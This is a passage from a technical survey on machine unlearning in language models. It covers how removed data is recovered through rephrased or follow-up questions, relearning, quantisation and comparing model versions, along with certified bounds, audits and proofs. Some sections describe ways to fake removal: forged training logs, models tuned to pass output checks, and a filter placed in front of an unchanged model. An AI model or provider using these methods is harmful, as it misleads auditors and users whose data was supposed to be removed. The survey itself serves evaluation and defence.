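The success rate was 87.5% for what they call the "unprotected base model", apparently the fine-tuned model before unlearning. On these figures, three methods with nearly perfect forget quality protected the authors little better than no unlearning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a blog post by the same researchers, describes this as a gap between appearing to forget and resisting recovery.

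The success rates probably overstate how much information was recovered. A human checked ten hand-picked answers without seeing the automatic judge's scores, and the two agreed on only seven, though ten answers are too few to estimate how often the judge is wrong. In one disagreement, the SimNPO model said that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the response 0.739, perhaps because the two sentences were otherwise alike. The judge's scores correlated strongly with word overlap (0.924) across all 1,280 answers, but word overlap also gives high scores to wrong answers that are worded like the right one. Revising failed prompts also gave each question several chances to produce a false success. In one case the judge made the opposite error, scoring a correct disclosure 0.190, which counted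 as a failure.

Gupta and colleagues also report no score for a model that never trained on the authors, so nobody knows how many answers such a model would have guessed correctly. Their main example of a successful recovery is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which his name suggests. Another is that he is male. A third is about how an author's LGBTQ+ identity influenced his work, but the question itself mentions that identity.

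Other answers are very unlikely to be guesses. The AltPO model named the Prix Goncourt as Al-Kuwaiti's award, and the NPO model reproduced verbatim a 27-word sentence about another author's parents. The leakage scores for the same question and wording were also almost uncorrelated between methods, with coefficients from −0.02 to 0.29. If easy guesses explained most of the successes, the same questions should have leaked from all four models. However, a noisy judge would also weaken the correlation. The experiment therefore shows that some training text survived and that ordinary users could reach it, but not how much survived.

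The contrast with forget quality is understandable because forget quality compares the probabilities of prepared sentences and, with 40 questions, misses large differences. Almost plain questions recovered the information at least 77.5% of the time, so most of the gap did not depend on clever wording. Checking the models' answers directly might have revealed much of the same leakage.

Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages. Only 2.95% of the answers leaked overall, with 10% leaking in German and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. For these questions, they counted an answer as leaked when the word overlap exceeded 0.3, so the figure cannot be compared with the success rates above. They also give no figure for translated questions before unlearning. TOFU is in English, so a small model trained on it may never have been able to give the answers in Japanese.

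### Follow-up questions in a conversation

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether a second attempt brings removed knowledge back. They used WMDP's four-option biology questions, so their results concern hazardous knowledge and not personal data. After the model's first answer, they either asked it to reconsider or told it that a wrong answer was wrong and excluded that option. GA and NPO in this table include a retain loss:

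| Model | First answer | After a request to reconsider | After excluding a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 67% | 66% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B, GA | 26% | 48% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B, NPO | 25% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 27% | 27% | 54% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63% | 55% | 82% |
| Zephyr-7B, GA | 25% | 33% | 70% |
| Zephyr-7B, NPO | 25% | 37% | 63% |
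| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 32% | 29% | 56% |

Telling a model that its answer is wrong rules out one option, so the scores in the last column are less dramatic than they look. A model that guesses gets a quarter of the questions right at first and a third of the rest on the second attempt, for a total of 50%. GA and NPO still scored well above that. On the questions that Llama's GA model first got wrong, it chose correctly from the remaining three options 67% of the time, twice the rate for guessing. Even the request to reconsider, which gives no hint about the answer, raised Llama's accuracy to around 50%. GA and NPO had apparently disrupted the model's first choice but left much of the information about the other options intact.

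Models unlearned with RMU stayed close to chance accuracy. But the Llama version changed its answer only 18% of the time when told it was wrong, while the original model almost always did. Pan and Wang interpret this as rigidity rather than erasure. Raising the learning rate had a similar effect with GA and NPO. The models recovered less knowledge, but they also stopped responding to corrections.

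Pan and Wang also asked the models five other questions before the test question and gave feedback on each answer. This had little effect. The Llama models unlearned with GA and NPO, again with a retain loss, rose from 26% to between 30% and 32%, and sociology questions helped about as much as questions about hazardous biology. These models' general knowledge scores on MMLU, which unlearning had cut from 57% to 30% or less, also rose. The earlier questions may therefore have restored some general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, with no particular effect on the hazardous knowledge.

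After RMU was used to make Llama forget hazardous biology, five questions on that subject lowered the model's MMLU score from 55% to 23%, which is worse than guessing. This is consistent with the evidence that words from the forget set act as triggers in RMU models.

### Finding out what a model was made to forget

The experiments described so far assume that the attacker already knows what to ask. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can also discover which questions a developer wanted the model to forget. These questions can themselves be sensitive. If an AI medical assistant answers most questions about a patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal suggests a connection between the patient and HIV that the developer meant to hide.

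The researchers removed part of what a model had learned about one subject, such as a person, and left the rest. The attacker could see only the model's text answers but had the retain set's questions, which supplied names and typical kinds of question. The attacker's software tried combinations of these, looked for unusual refusals, and used more of its limited queries on the names that kept producing them.

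The experiments tested the attack against three unlearning methods, including NPO, on three models and three benchmarks. When the developer removed information about a single subject (or, in one benchmark, a single pair), the attack identified it in every run. It also reconstructed 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the benchmark. On TOFU it used 5,000 queries, out of about 804,000 possible combinations. For NPO it recovered 94% of the forgotten questions on average, but only 53% of the questions it flagged were in the forget set. When the developer removed two subjects, the attack still ranked both at the top, but it sometimes gave the wrong number of removed subjects.

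A good score for suppressing answers did not protect a model from the attack. On one benchmark, the NPO models' answers had no overlap with the forgotten ones, yet the attack still reconstructed 96% of the questions.

The attack requires that the forgotten name appear in the retained material and that unlearning visibly change the model's answers. Au and colleagues group NPO with methods that train refusals, although NPO's loss contains no preferred answer. An NPO model that produces nonsense instead of a refusal would leave a different trace, which the attack's search might miss.

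They discuss defences but don't test any. Varying the wording of refusals would probably not help, because the attack also compares their meaning and combines evidence from many queries. Refusing more questions would make the model less useful and could still leave a visible boundary. They conclude that an outsider should be unable to tell from a model's behaviour which questions it was made to forget. A retrained model would nearly meet this standard, since nobody trained it to treat those questions differently.

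### Reading facts from activations

Someone with the weights can inspect a model's activations as well as its answers. Removing two directions from an RMU model's activations restored much of the performance it had lost on hazardous biology questions. GPT-J's intermediate layers still revealed many of the facts that researchers had deleted with ROME. Neither recovery method trains the model, so neither can add the answers to it.

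Finding nothing in the activations is only weak evidence that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that linear probes recover little from RMU models, although other attacks can still make them give the answers. A probe reads only the activations that a particular prompt produces. The weights may contain information that does not appear in those activations, and further training can bring it out.

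### Relearning and the control for new learning

Relearning means training an unlearned model a little further until the removed information returns. In the experiments on NPO's sharp minimum, training on 60 forget-set examples was enough to restore a model's score on hazardous biology. The training may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have taught the model the material again.

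Deeb and Roger separate these explanations, starting from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the fact is that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. An unlearning method has removed it only if the resulting weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the true year been 1949. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training and $U$ for the unlearning method. The condition is

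$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, even a perfect analysis of the weights would reveal nothing about the year.

Nobody can compute this for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. They collect facts that a model cannot work out from one another, and apply an unlearning method to all of them.
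2. They divide the facts into a training set $T$ and a test set $V$.
3. They train the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$.

Training on $T$ should not teach the model the facts in $V$, but it can undo a general tendency to suppress the answers. If accuracy on $V$ returns, the facts were probably still in the weights.

They used mainly Llama-3-8B, with 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. Three collections contained material that the model had learned in its main training run: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions from which they had removed overlapping items. They measured

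$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested: RMU, gradient difference (GA with a retain loss) and training on random wrong answers. When RMU was made so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the model still had high accuracy on the forgotten years after the extra training.

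The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, so the 88% figure overstates how much knowledge survived. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% would correspond to a score of about 62%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so roughly four-fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing would remain, which is still most of the knowledge.

The fourth collection paired invented names with random birth years, so Deeb and Roger could take a model that had never seen any of these birthdays and train it on $T$. Its accuracy on $V$ reached at most 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the training taught it very little about the facts in $V$. The other three collections did not allow this check. Historical events, for example, appear in the training data of every large model.

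All three methods failed on material from the main training run, but two of them did better on the invented birthdays, which the models had to learn through fine-tuning before they could unlearn them. The recovery rate for the birthdays was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate below 35% is close to guessing, so these two methods may really have removed facts that the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason for caution about TOFU, which also relies on fine-tuning.

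Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect facts that are hidden individually. They stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half still contained the information. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the targeted birthdays from 98% to 35%, while the model still answered most questions about other people's birthdays. Training on some of the targeted birthdays brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. The test could still miss facts if each were hidden in a different place, so a low recovery rate does not prove removal.

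They also tried it on RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning less effective. Once they had searched more widely for good training settings, fine-tuning brought the defended model to about the same accuracy as the original model.

### Storing the weights at lower precision

Information can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits, a step called quantisation, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the designers of NPO) shows that this can undo unlearning. The team tested GA and NPO on MUSE's news articles and books. Models unlearned with a retain loss or a KL penalty kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83%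 after 4-bit quantisation. For GA with a KL penalty on the Harry Potter books, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%.

The cause is rounding. For a block of weights stored in $N$ bits, quantisation replaces each weight $w$ with

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Suppose the largest weight in the block is 0.08, so that $\Delta$ is 0.01 with 4 bits. If unlearning changes another weight from 0.0312 to 0.0309, both values round to 0.03 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, $\Delta$ is 0.000625 and the two values round to different numbers, so the change survives.

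Developers keep the weight changes in unlearning small to protect the model's utility. They typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while Llama-3-8B's main training run peaked at 0.0003, and a retain loss or KL penalty limits the changes further. When quantisation rounds the weights, the original and unlearned models become nearly identical. Plain GA has no retain loss or KL penalty, but it ruins the model, so a low score after quantisation would not show that the unlearning worked well.

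Zhang and colleagues tried a larger learning rate only on the parts of the model most closely connected with the forget set. This reduced the recovery, but the results depended heavily on the settings and the unlearned models were unstable.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) is another possible defence. It freezes the original weights and confines the change to a small set of added weights, which makes the change large enough to survive rounding. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) tested this with Llama-2-7B. For GA with a KL penalty on the books, PrivLeak after 4-bit quantisation improved from −25.68 to −5.86, just outside MUSE's passing range. For NPO with a retain loss, utility after quantisation rose from 50.2 to 58.1. The reported memorisation scores were close to zero, lower than would be expected of a retrained model.

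Quantisation changes every model's scores a little, so a fair test also quantises the original and retrained models. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) does this for its own method, MASC. These are the scores for the news articles at full precision and with 4 bits:

| Model | Wording of the forget set | Knowledge of the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.3 → 46.4 | 66.5 → 54.3 |
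| Retrained | 20.3 → 20.1 | 32.6 → 35.4 |
| MASC | 1.1 → 5.8 | 19.4 → 28.8 |

After rounding, MASC's knowledge score rose by 9.4 points, compared with 2.8 for the retrained model, so rounding probably brought some information back. MASC's score still remained below that of the retrained model, which had never seen the articles. This is a much better result than those for GA and NPO, but it does not prove that every fact is gone.

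### Comparing the model before and after

An attacker who has both the old and new versions of a model can use the difference between them as a guide to what the developer removed. This works even after exact unlearning, which leaves nothing from the forget set in the retrained model, because the old model still contains information from that set and the comparison makes it easier to find.

Suppose that after "Ana Ruiz, telephone", the old model gives "600" a probability of 0.40 and the true "555" a probability of 0.30. Someone with only that model would guess "600". If the retrained model gives "600" a probability of 0.42 and "555" a probability of 0.001, then "555" has become 300 times less likely while "600" has barely changed, so the page that the developer removed probably contained "555".

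Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, built an attack on this principle. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B on a dataset, then went back to the models as they were before fine-tuning and repeated it without a tenth of the data. For the news articles the attacker had the first half of each passage, and for TOFU the question. The table shows how often the attack reproduced the rest exactly:

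| Data and model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles, Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

They repeated the test with synthetic patient records, assuming an attacker who knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth or date of visit. The old version alone gave an exact match for 14% of the records, both versions together for 21%, and the new version alone for none.

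Someone with only the new model recovered almost nothing, so these results do not show that retraining leaves the data in it. Retraining protects people against everyone who lacks the old model. An attacker who has the old model can already extract a good deal from it, and can do so more successfully once the new model is released. This gain was largest when the old model had memorised the data moderately well, and it shrank with more training, because more could then be extracted from the old model alone.

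An attacker can easily obtain the old version if the developer published its weights, since people who downloaded them can keep them. If the model runs only on a company's servers, the attacker would need to have saved its token probabilities for the same passages before the unlearning, and the service would need to have revealed them. With ROME, subtracting the old weights from the new ones can also identify the person an edit concerned.

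Wu and colleagues tested two defences on the news articles with Phi-1.5. One added unrelated text to the retraining data, so that the removal would not be the only difference between the versions. Adding unrelated text ten times the size of the forget set more than doubled the compute needed for retraining but reduced the attack's success only slightly.

The other defence, borrowed from differential privacy, added random noise to each training update. With enough noise, an attacker with both the old and new models had little advantage over one with only the old model. But with that much noise, the new model performed barely better on the retain set than it had before any fine-tuning.

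## Why test results do not amount to a guarantee

Adding noise during training lowers accuracy but makes proofs possible. *Certified unlearning* is approximate unlearning with a proved limit on how far the result can differ from a model that was never trained on the forget set. This limits what any test could find, including tests that nobody has invented yet, whereas a test result shows only what one set of questions or one attack found.

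### The (ε, δ) bound

Write $D$ for the training data, $F$ for the forget set, $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Both procedures involve chance, so each gives a distribution over models. $U$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified if, for every forget set $F$ and every set $T$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, F) \in T] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in T] + \delta,$$

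and if the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged.

$T$ can stand for any test. It might contain all the models that give out Ana Ruiz's number, or all those on which a certain attack raises an alarm. The bound limits how much more often unlearned models fall into $T$ than retrained ones do. The number $\varepsilon$ sets the permitted ratio, and $\delta$ is a small extra probability that allows for rare exceptions. Suppose an attack raises an alarm on 1% of retrained models and $\delta$ is negligible:

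| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Most unlearned models on which it can raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

If both numbers are zero, the unlearning is exact. At $\varepsilon = 5$ the certificate already permits almost anything.

Researchers disagree about what an unlearned model should be compared with. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) allows comparison with the output of any procedure that uses only the retain set, not just ordinary retraining. Under that definition, a developer who discarded the model and returned the same untrained one every time would achieve $\varepsilon = 0$, so a certificate is of little use without a separate measure of utility. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) uses a stricter definition, in which the comparison model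 is trained on the retain set and then goes through the same unlearning procedure with nothing to forget.

### What the proofs assume

Most certified methods move the weights close to where retraining would have put them, bound the remaining distance, and add enough random noise to hide it. This works because two bell curves overlap almost completely when their centres are close together relative to their width, so a value from one could almost as easily have come from the other.

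*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) gives a formula for the noise. If the weights are within a distance $e$ of the retrained optimum, Gaussian noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{e}{\varepsilon} \max\left\{1,\; 2\sqrt{2 \ln \tfrac{2}{\delta}}\right\}$$

is enough, for $\varepsilon$ below 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\sigma$ is about 20 times $e$. Every weight receives noise, so the paper's limit on the final distance from the optimum is $\sqrt{e^2 + \sigma^2 d}$ for a model with $d$ weights. With 7 billion weights, that would be about 1.7 million times $e$. A developer would have to come extremely close to the retrained optimum first, or the noise would ruin the model.

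Bounding $e$ requires assumptions, most commonly that the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl). *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) notes that most certified methods need a convex loss or a single lowest point, and that only a handful work without either. The loss of a language model has many low points, and two training runs can end near different ones.

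Proofs also need a limit on gradients. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) describes an approach that sets the noise from an upper bound on the size of the retain loss's gradient at the unlearned weights. That gradient would be zero at the retrained optimum, so its size indicates how much unlearning remains. Other methods use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that plain GA ignores. For 7 billion weights it has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so a developer can only approximate it, and a proof must also account for the approximation error.

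Model clipping, the method in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, does not require a convex loss. It shrinks the weights until they lie within a fixed distance $C$ of zero, so any two models clipped this way are at most $2C$ apart, whatever data they were trained on. It then takes a series of noisy steps, shrinking the weights again as needed, until the noise hides the remaining difference between the models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set follows to restore the model's abilities, and it cannot weaken the guarantee because it uses no forget-set data. The drawback is that the noise also erases things the model should have kept.

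None of the four methods in general use has a proven $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ bound. Suppose the training software fixed all its random choices in advance. GA would then always produce one model, and retraining would always produce a different one. If $T$ contained only GA's model, the probability of getting a model in $T$ would be 1 under GA and 0 under retraining, so the inequality could hold only with $\delta = 1$, which guarantees nothing. Real training is random, so the two distributions may overlap, but nobody has proved how much.

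The theorem about NPO applies only to a simple classifier. It limits how far the model drifts from the original but does not bound its distance from a retrained model. RMU uses a random vector as a target for the activations, and this does not mask what remains in the weights. ROME's formula guarantees a new output for only one key. *PrivUn* (2026) describes fine-tuning methods for removing private data as trading theoretical guarantees for efficiency.

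### Certificates for language models

Certified methods for language models usually depend on choices the developer makes before training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes one, DP2Unlearning, which starts from a model trained with differential privacy and certifies that a removed example's influence is below a stated threshold. The noise that differential privacy adds during training lowers the model's quality, especially when the training text is large and varied. A model already in use cannot gain this guarantee if it was trained without differential privacy.

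Differential privacy also protects one example at a time, and the protection weakens when a person appears in several. By the standard rule, $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by the number of examples. If Ana Ruiz is on 20 pages and the model has $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for each page, $\varepsilon$ for all 20 together is 10, which is practically no protection.

*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) applies its guarantee to the data. Here too, the developer must plan before the first training run, by preparing a privacy-protected version of the dataset. After a removal, a forgotten record can influence the model only through this version.

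*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a method in which a verifier checks each answer against the goals of the removal, and the system revises the answer until it is acceptable. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for limiting how often a system makes errors, so the assurance covers the answers but does not show what the weights contain. It also depends on the verifier, which the paper assumes is only approximately correct.

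### What a clean sample shows

A developer without a certificate can still put a statistical limit on leaks. Suppose the developer draws $n$ questions at random from a large pool and none of the answers leaks. If the true share of leaking questions were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$p \leq 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

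| Questions without a leak | Upper limit on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A test of 1,000 questions that finds no leaks is consistent with a leak rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a service that answers a million such questions a day could leak personal data 3,000 times daily.

The limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way from the same pool. If the pool contains plain English questions, the result does not cover role-play, unusual tokenisation or further training of the model. An attacker searches for questions that work instead of drawing them at random. The limit is also an average over everyone in the pool. If the 1,000 questions cover 200 people equally, only five are about Ana Ruiz, and the upper limit for her alone is 45%.

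Errors in judging the answers add to the uncertainty from sampling. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests samples from image generators to calculate an upper limit on the leak rate, and adds its classifiers' error rates to the sampling margin. If the classifier error is 5%, the certified limit cannot fall below 5%, however many images the developer samples. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any number of leaks but gives a looser limit when there are none. For 1,000 samples with no leaks and a perfect classifier, the limit is 3.9%, compared with 0.3% from a calculation specific to zero leaks.

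### The same weights from different data

Examining the weights themselves does not settle the matter either. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that a model's owner may be able to construct a plausible training history that leaves out the forget set and ends in exactly the weights the model already has. Their argument runs as follows:

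1. Training moves the weights by the average gradient over a batch of examples. Different batches can have the same average. In one dimension, gradients of 1 and 5 average 3, and so do gradients of 2 and 4.
2. The owner has a log of the training run, with the saved weights and the batch used at every step.
3. For each step whose batch contained the example to be forgotten, the owner looks for another batch without it that produces almost the same update, and writes that batch into the log.
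4. An inspector repeats each step from the saved weights. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the inspector has to tolerate small discrepancies, and the altered steps pass.
5. The altered log now describes training without the example, yet the weights have not changed. By a definition that looks only at weights, the same model has both learned from the example and never seen it.

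Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. Large batches make forging easier because their average updates vary less. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of a single example's update, the average over $b$ examples lies at least $\epsilon$ from its mean with probability at most $\sigma^2/(b\epsilon^2)$, so two large batches will usually give similar updates.

The experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 examples, simple random search found replacement batches whose updates differed from the original updates by about 0.000001. The difference stayed below 0.0001 even when the search could use only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the dataset.

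They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. An owner can prove that they ran a particular algorithm, and an auditor has to inspect that process. This also applies to certified methods, since a bound on $U$ guarantees nothing if the owner never ran $U$.

The experiments do not show that every removal can be forged. Handwritten digits resemble each other much more than web pages do, and the general theorem assumes that the owner can choose the batch size and draw as much new data as needed. Thudi and colleagues also expect stricter inspections to catch some forgeries. To replace the Ruiz page, an owner would need other pages that together make "555 0142" more probable after her name, which is hard if no other page contains the number. Reciting the number is therefore still strong evidence that a model trained on it, but if a model does not recite it, we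 can tell little about how the model was trained.

### What each party can check

How much anyone can verify depends on their access to the model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, separates those that examine a model's responses from those that examine its parameters. It cites evidence that a model can pass one check and fail another, which lets a provider present only the favourable result.

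| Who checks | What they have | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| A user | answers, and sometimes probabilities | that the model still leaks something they asked about |
| An auditor | activations of the model before and after | that the model now processes the forget set differently |
| The developer | weights, training data and code | how a retrained model would score, at the cost of retraining |

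A user sees only what the provider returns. Some proposals have users plant marked examples in their data before training and later check whether the model still reacts to the marks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *TAPE* that the effect of such marks disappears faster than that of the rest of the data. In a test with handwritten digits, accuracy on the marked examples had fallen to zero while accuracy on the genuine data to be removed was still around 80%. Accuracy was about as high on unseen digits, so the 80% does not show that the genuine data still affected the model. Even so, the loss of the marks was clearly no evidence that the effect of the genuine data had gone. Users would also have to mark their data before training, when few people know which of it they will want removed.

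TAPE instead compares the model's output probabilities before and after unlearning. The user trains a second network to reconstruct the removed examples from the difference. A closer reconstruction means the update removed more information. This works only if the user saved the earlier outputs and the service reveals probabilities. The tests used images.

**An auditor with activations** can look behind the outputs. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, made image classifiers' outputs look unlearned while their internal representations stayed unchanged, which deceived output-based checks about 97% of the time. Their own check, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), runs forget-set examples and similar retained examples through the old and new models. It compares four things:

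- which components of the activations are active
- the direction of the whole activation vector
- which other examples have the most similar activations
- how closely an example resembles others with the same label

RUV accepts the provider's claim if at least two of these changed more for the forget set than chance would explain. It was right in 98.9% of cases when the request covered a whole class of images and in 94.9% when it covered individual images. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions.

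All these models were image classifiers, so the accuracies are weak evidence about chatbots. The auditor also needs the original model and the forget set, and must trust the system that reports the activations. A change in activations does not prove removal, because an RMU model might well pass such a check even though much of its lost knowledge can be recovered.

**A provider** that keeps both models can measure the change directly. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose showing users how much less probable their data has become. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, they average the fall in log-probability over the answer's tokens:

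$$G(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

A method is "auditable" if $G$ clearly separates the forget set from the retain set. They tested eleven methods on TOFU, and none met all four of their criteria. These are some of the results:

| Method | Auditable | Hides the removal from outsiders | Forgets | Retains |
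|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | no | partly | no | no |
| NPO | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SimNPO | yes | partly | partly | no |
| RMU | yes | no | yes | no |

Tiwary and colleagues present their remedy as a way to construct evidence of deletion by design, but it shows how weak this evidence is. It first trains the model to raise $G$ on the forget set to a target of 6, at which each token is typically about 400 times less probable than before. The system then answers users with drafts from the original model, and replaces any draft that $G$ marks as belonging to the forget set. The original model, which learned the data, stays in service, so a user could receive a convincing score for data that the provider has only filtered.

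Unlike outsiders, the developer can retrain the model and check whether the test itself works. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. On the retrained models, a membership inference attack should be unable to distinguish those 200 from other unseen texts, so its AUC should be near 0.5.

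| Texts | Llama-3.2-1B, retrained | Qwen2.5-1.5B, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 | 0.257 |

On the book texts, the test would have rejected even a perfect removal. Its "unseen" texts came from different books than the forget set, and the attack seems to have detected that difference. When Gulati and Wunder took unseen texts from the same source as the forget set, the AUC for Qwen moved to 0.523. They ran this check on only one model, after they had seen the problem.

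They then judged GA with a retain loss, NPO with training on the retain set, and SCRUB, which trains a student model to imitate the original except on the forget set. They used the ArxivMIA texts and Llama, where the test had worked. To pass, a model needed an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. Its loss on the forget set had to rise by at least half as much as under retraining, with its loss on the retain set changing little. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) could rise by no more than 10% on retained or held-out text. They ran each setting three times, and all three runs had to pass.

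Four of the seven GA settings in one series had an average AUC in the passing range on the membership test, but their perplexity on retained text had risen at least twelvefold, and in the worst case almost 50 million-fold. A developer who ran only that test would have counted these ruined models as successes. Further training on new texts, with nothing deleted, also moved the loss on the forget set 13% of the way to that of a model retrained without the forget set.

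These results cover small models, short fine-tuning runs and a limited range of settings. Gulati and Wunder do not claim that the methods always fail.

### Testing a claimed ε

Audits can refute a guarantee more easily than they can support one. Sarmasarkar and colleagues designed an audit that estimates the smallest $\varepsilon$ compatible with what an attacker can find out. It works like this:

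1. Divide a pool of examples into batches. Choose half of the batches at random, train on them together with the retain set, and leave out the other half.
2. Unlearn the chosen batches.
3. Have an attacker, who knows the algorithms, the starting weights and the order of the data, guess from the finished model which batches it had trained on.
4. Repeat with new random choices, and count the right guesses.

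After perfect unlearning, the attacker would be right about half the time. A higher score yields a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence. They audited methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and on a small network that predicts Shakespeare's text letter by letter:

| Method | Lower bound on $\varepsilon$, CIFAR-100 | Lower bound on $\varepsilon$, Shakespeare |
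|---|---|---|
| Model clipping (certified) | about 0 | not tested |
| GA, then fine-tuning on the retain set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set only | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Hessian-based method | 142.5 | 4.18 |

The CIFAR-100 figures are for randomly drawn forget sets. The Hessian-based method has a proof, but the proof requires a convex loss, and the image network's loss is not convex. The method's bound was the highest of all despite the proof, which shows why a certificate's assumptions should be checked before it is quoted.

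The low numbers are harder to interpret. GA's 0.17 on Shakespeare means that this attacker learned almost nothing, but another attacker might learn more. Model clipping scored about 0 even when the researchers set its certified $\varepsilon$ to 100,000, which is too high to guarantee anything. Its audit was also less sensitive, with 6 large batches and 100 runs, while the audits of the uncertified methods on CIFAR-100 used 4,500 single images. By the paper's formula, 100 perfect runs with 6 batches would give a lower bound of only about 3.2. The contrast between 0 and 79.5 therefore exaggerates the difference between the methods, although the attacker did fail against model clipping. Two of the three researchers had helped to design model clipping.

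### Proofs of process

If the weights cannot show what happened, a provider can try to prove what it did. Three kinds of evidence are available:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training log | each recorded step is plausible | storing many copies of the weights, and repeating steps to check them | forged batches |
| Cryptographic proof | an agreed program ran on committed data | very long computation | copies of the data under another identifier |
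| Secure hardware | a known program ran on a genuine chip | special hardware, slower training | flaws in the program or the chip |

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of cryptography for erasure requests. The provider publishes hashes of the model, the training data and a list of deleted records. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but reveals nothing useful about it. With every update, the provider proves that it ran the agreed training or unlearning program and that no record on the deleted list is in the training data. Nobody can remove an entry from that list, so the provider cannot secretly put the same record back later.

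However, it could put the same information back under a new identifier. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem aside because an honest user might submit identical data. Their proof would also not cover a second page containing Ana Ruiz's number.

The cost is high even for tiny models. They trained a linear regression, one of the simplest models there is, on 100 examples with 10 features each, and then removed 10 examples:

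| Step | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
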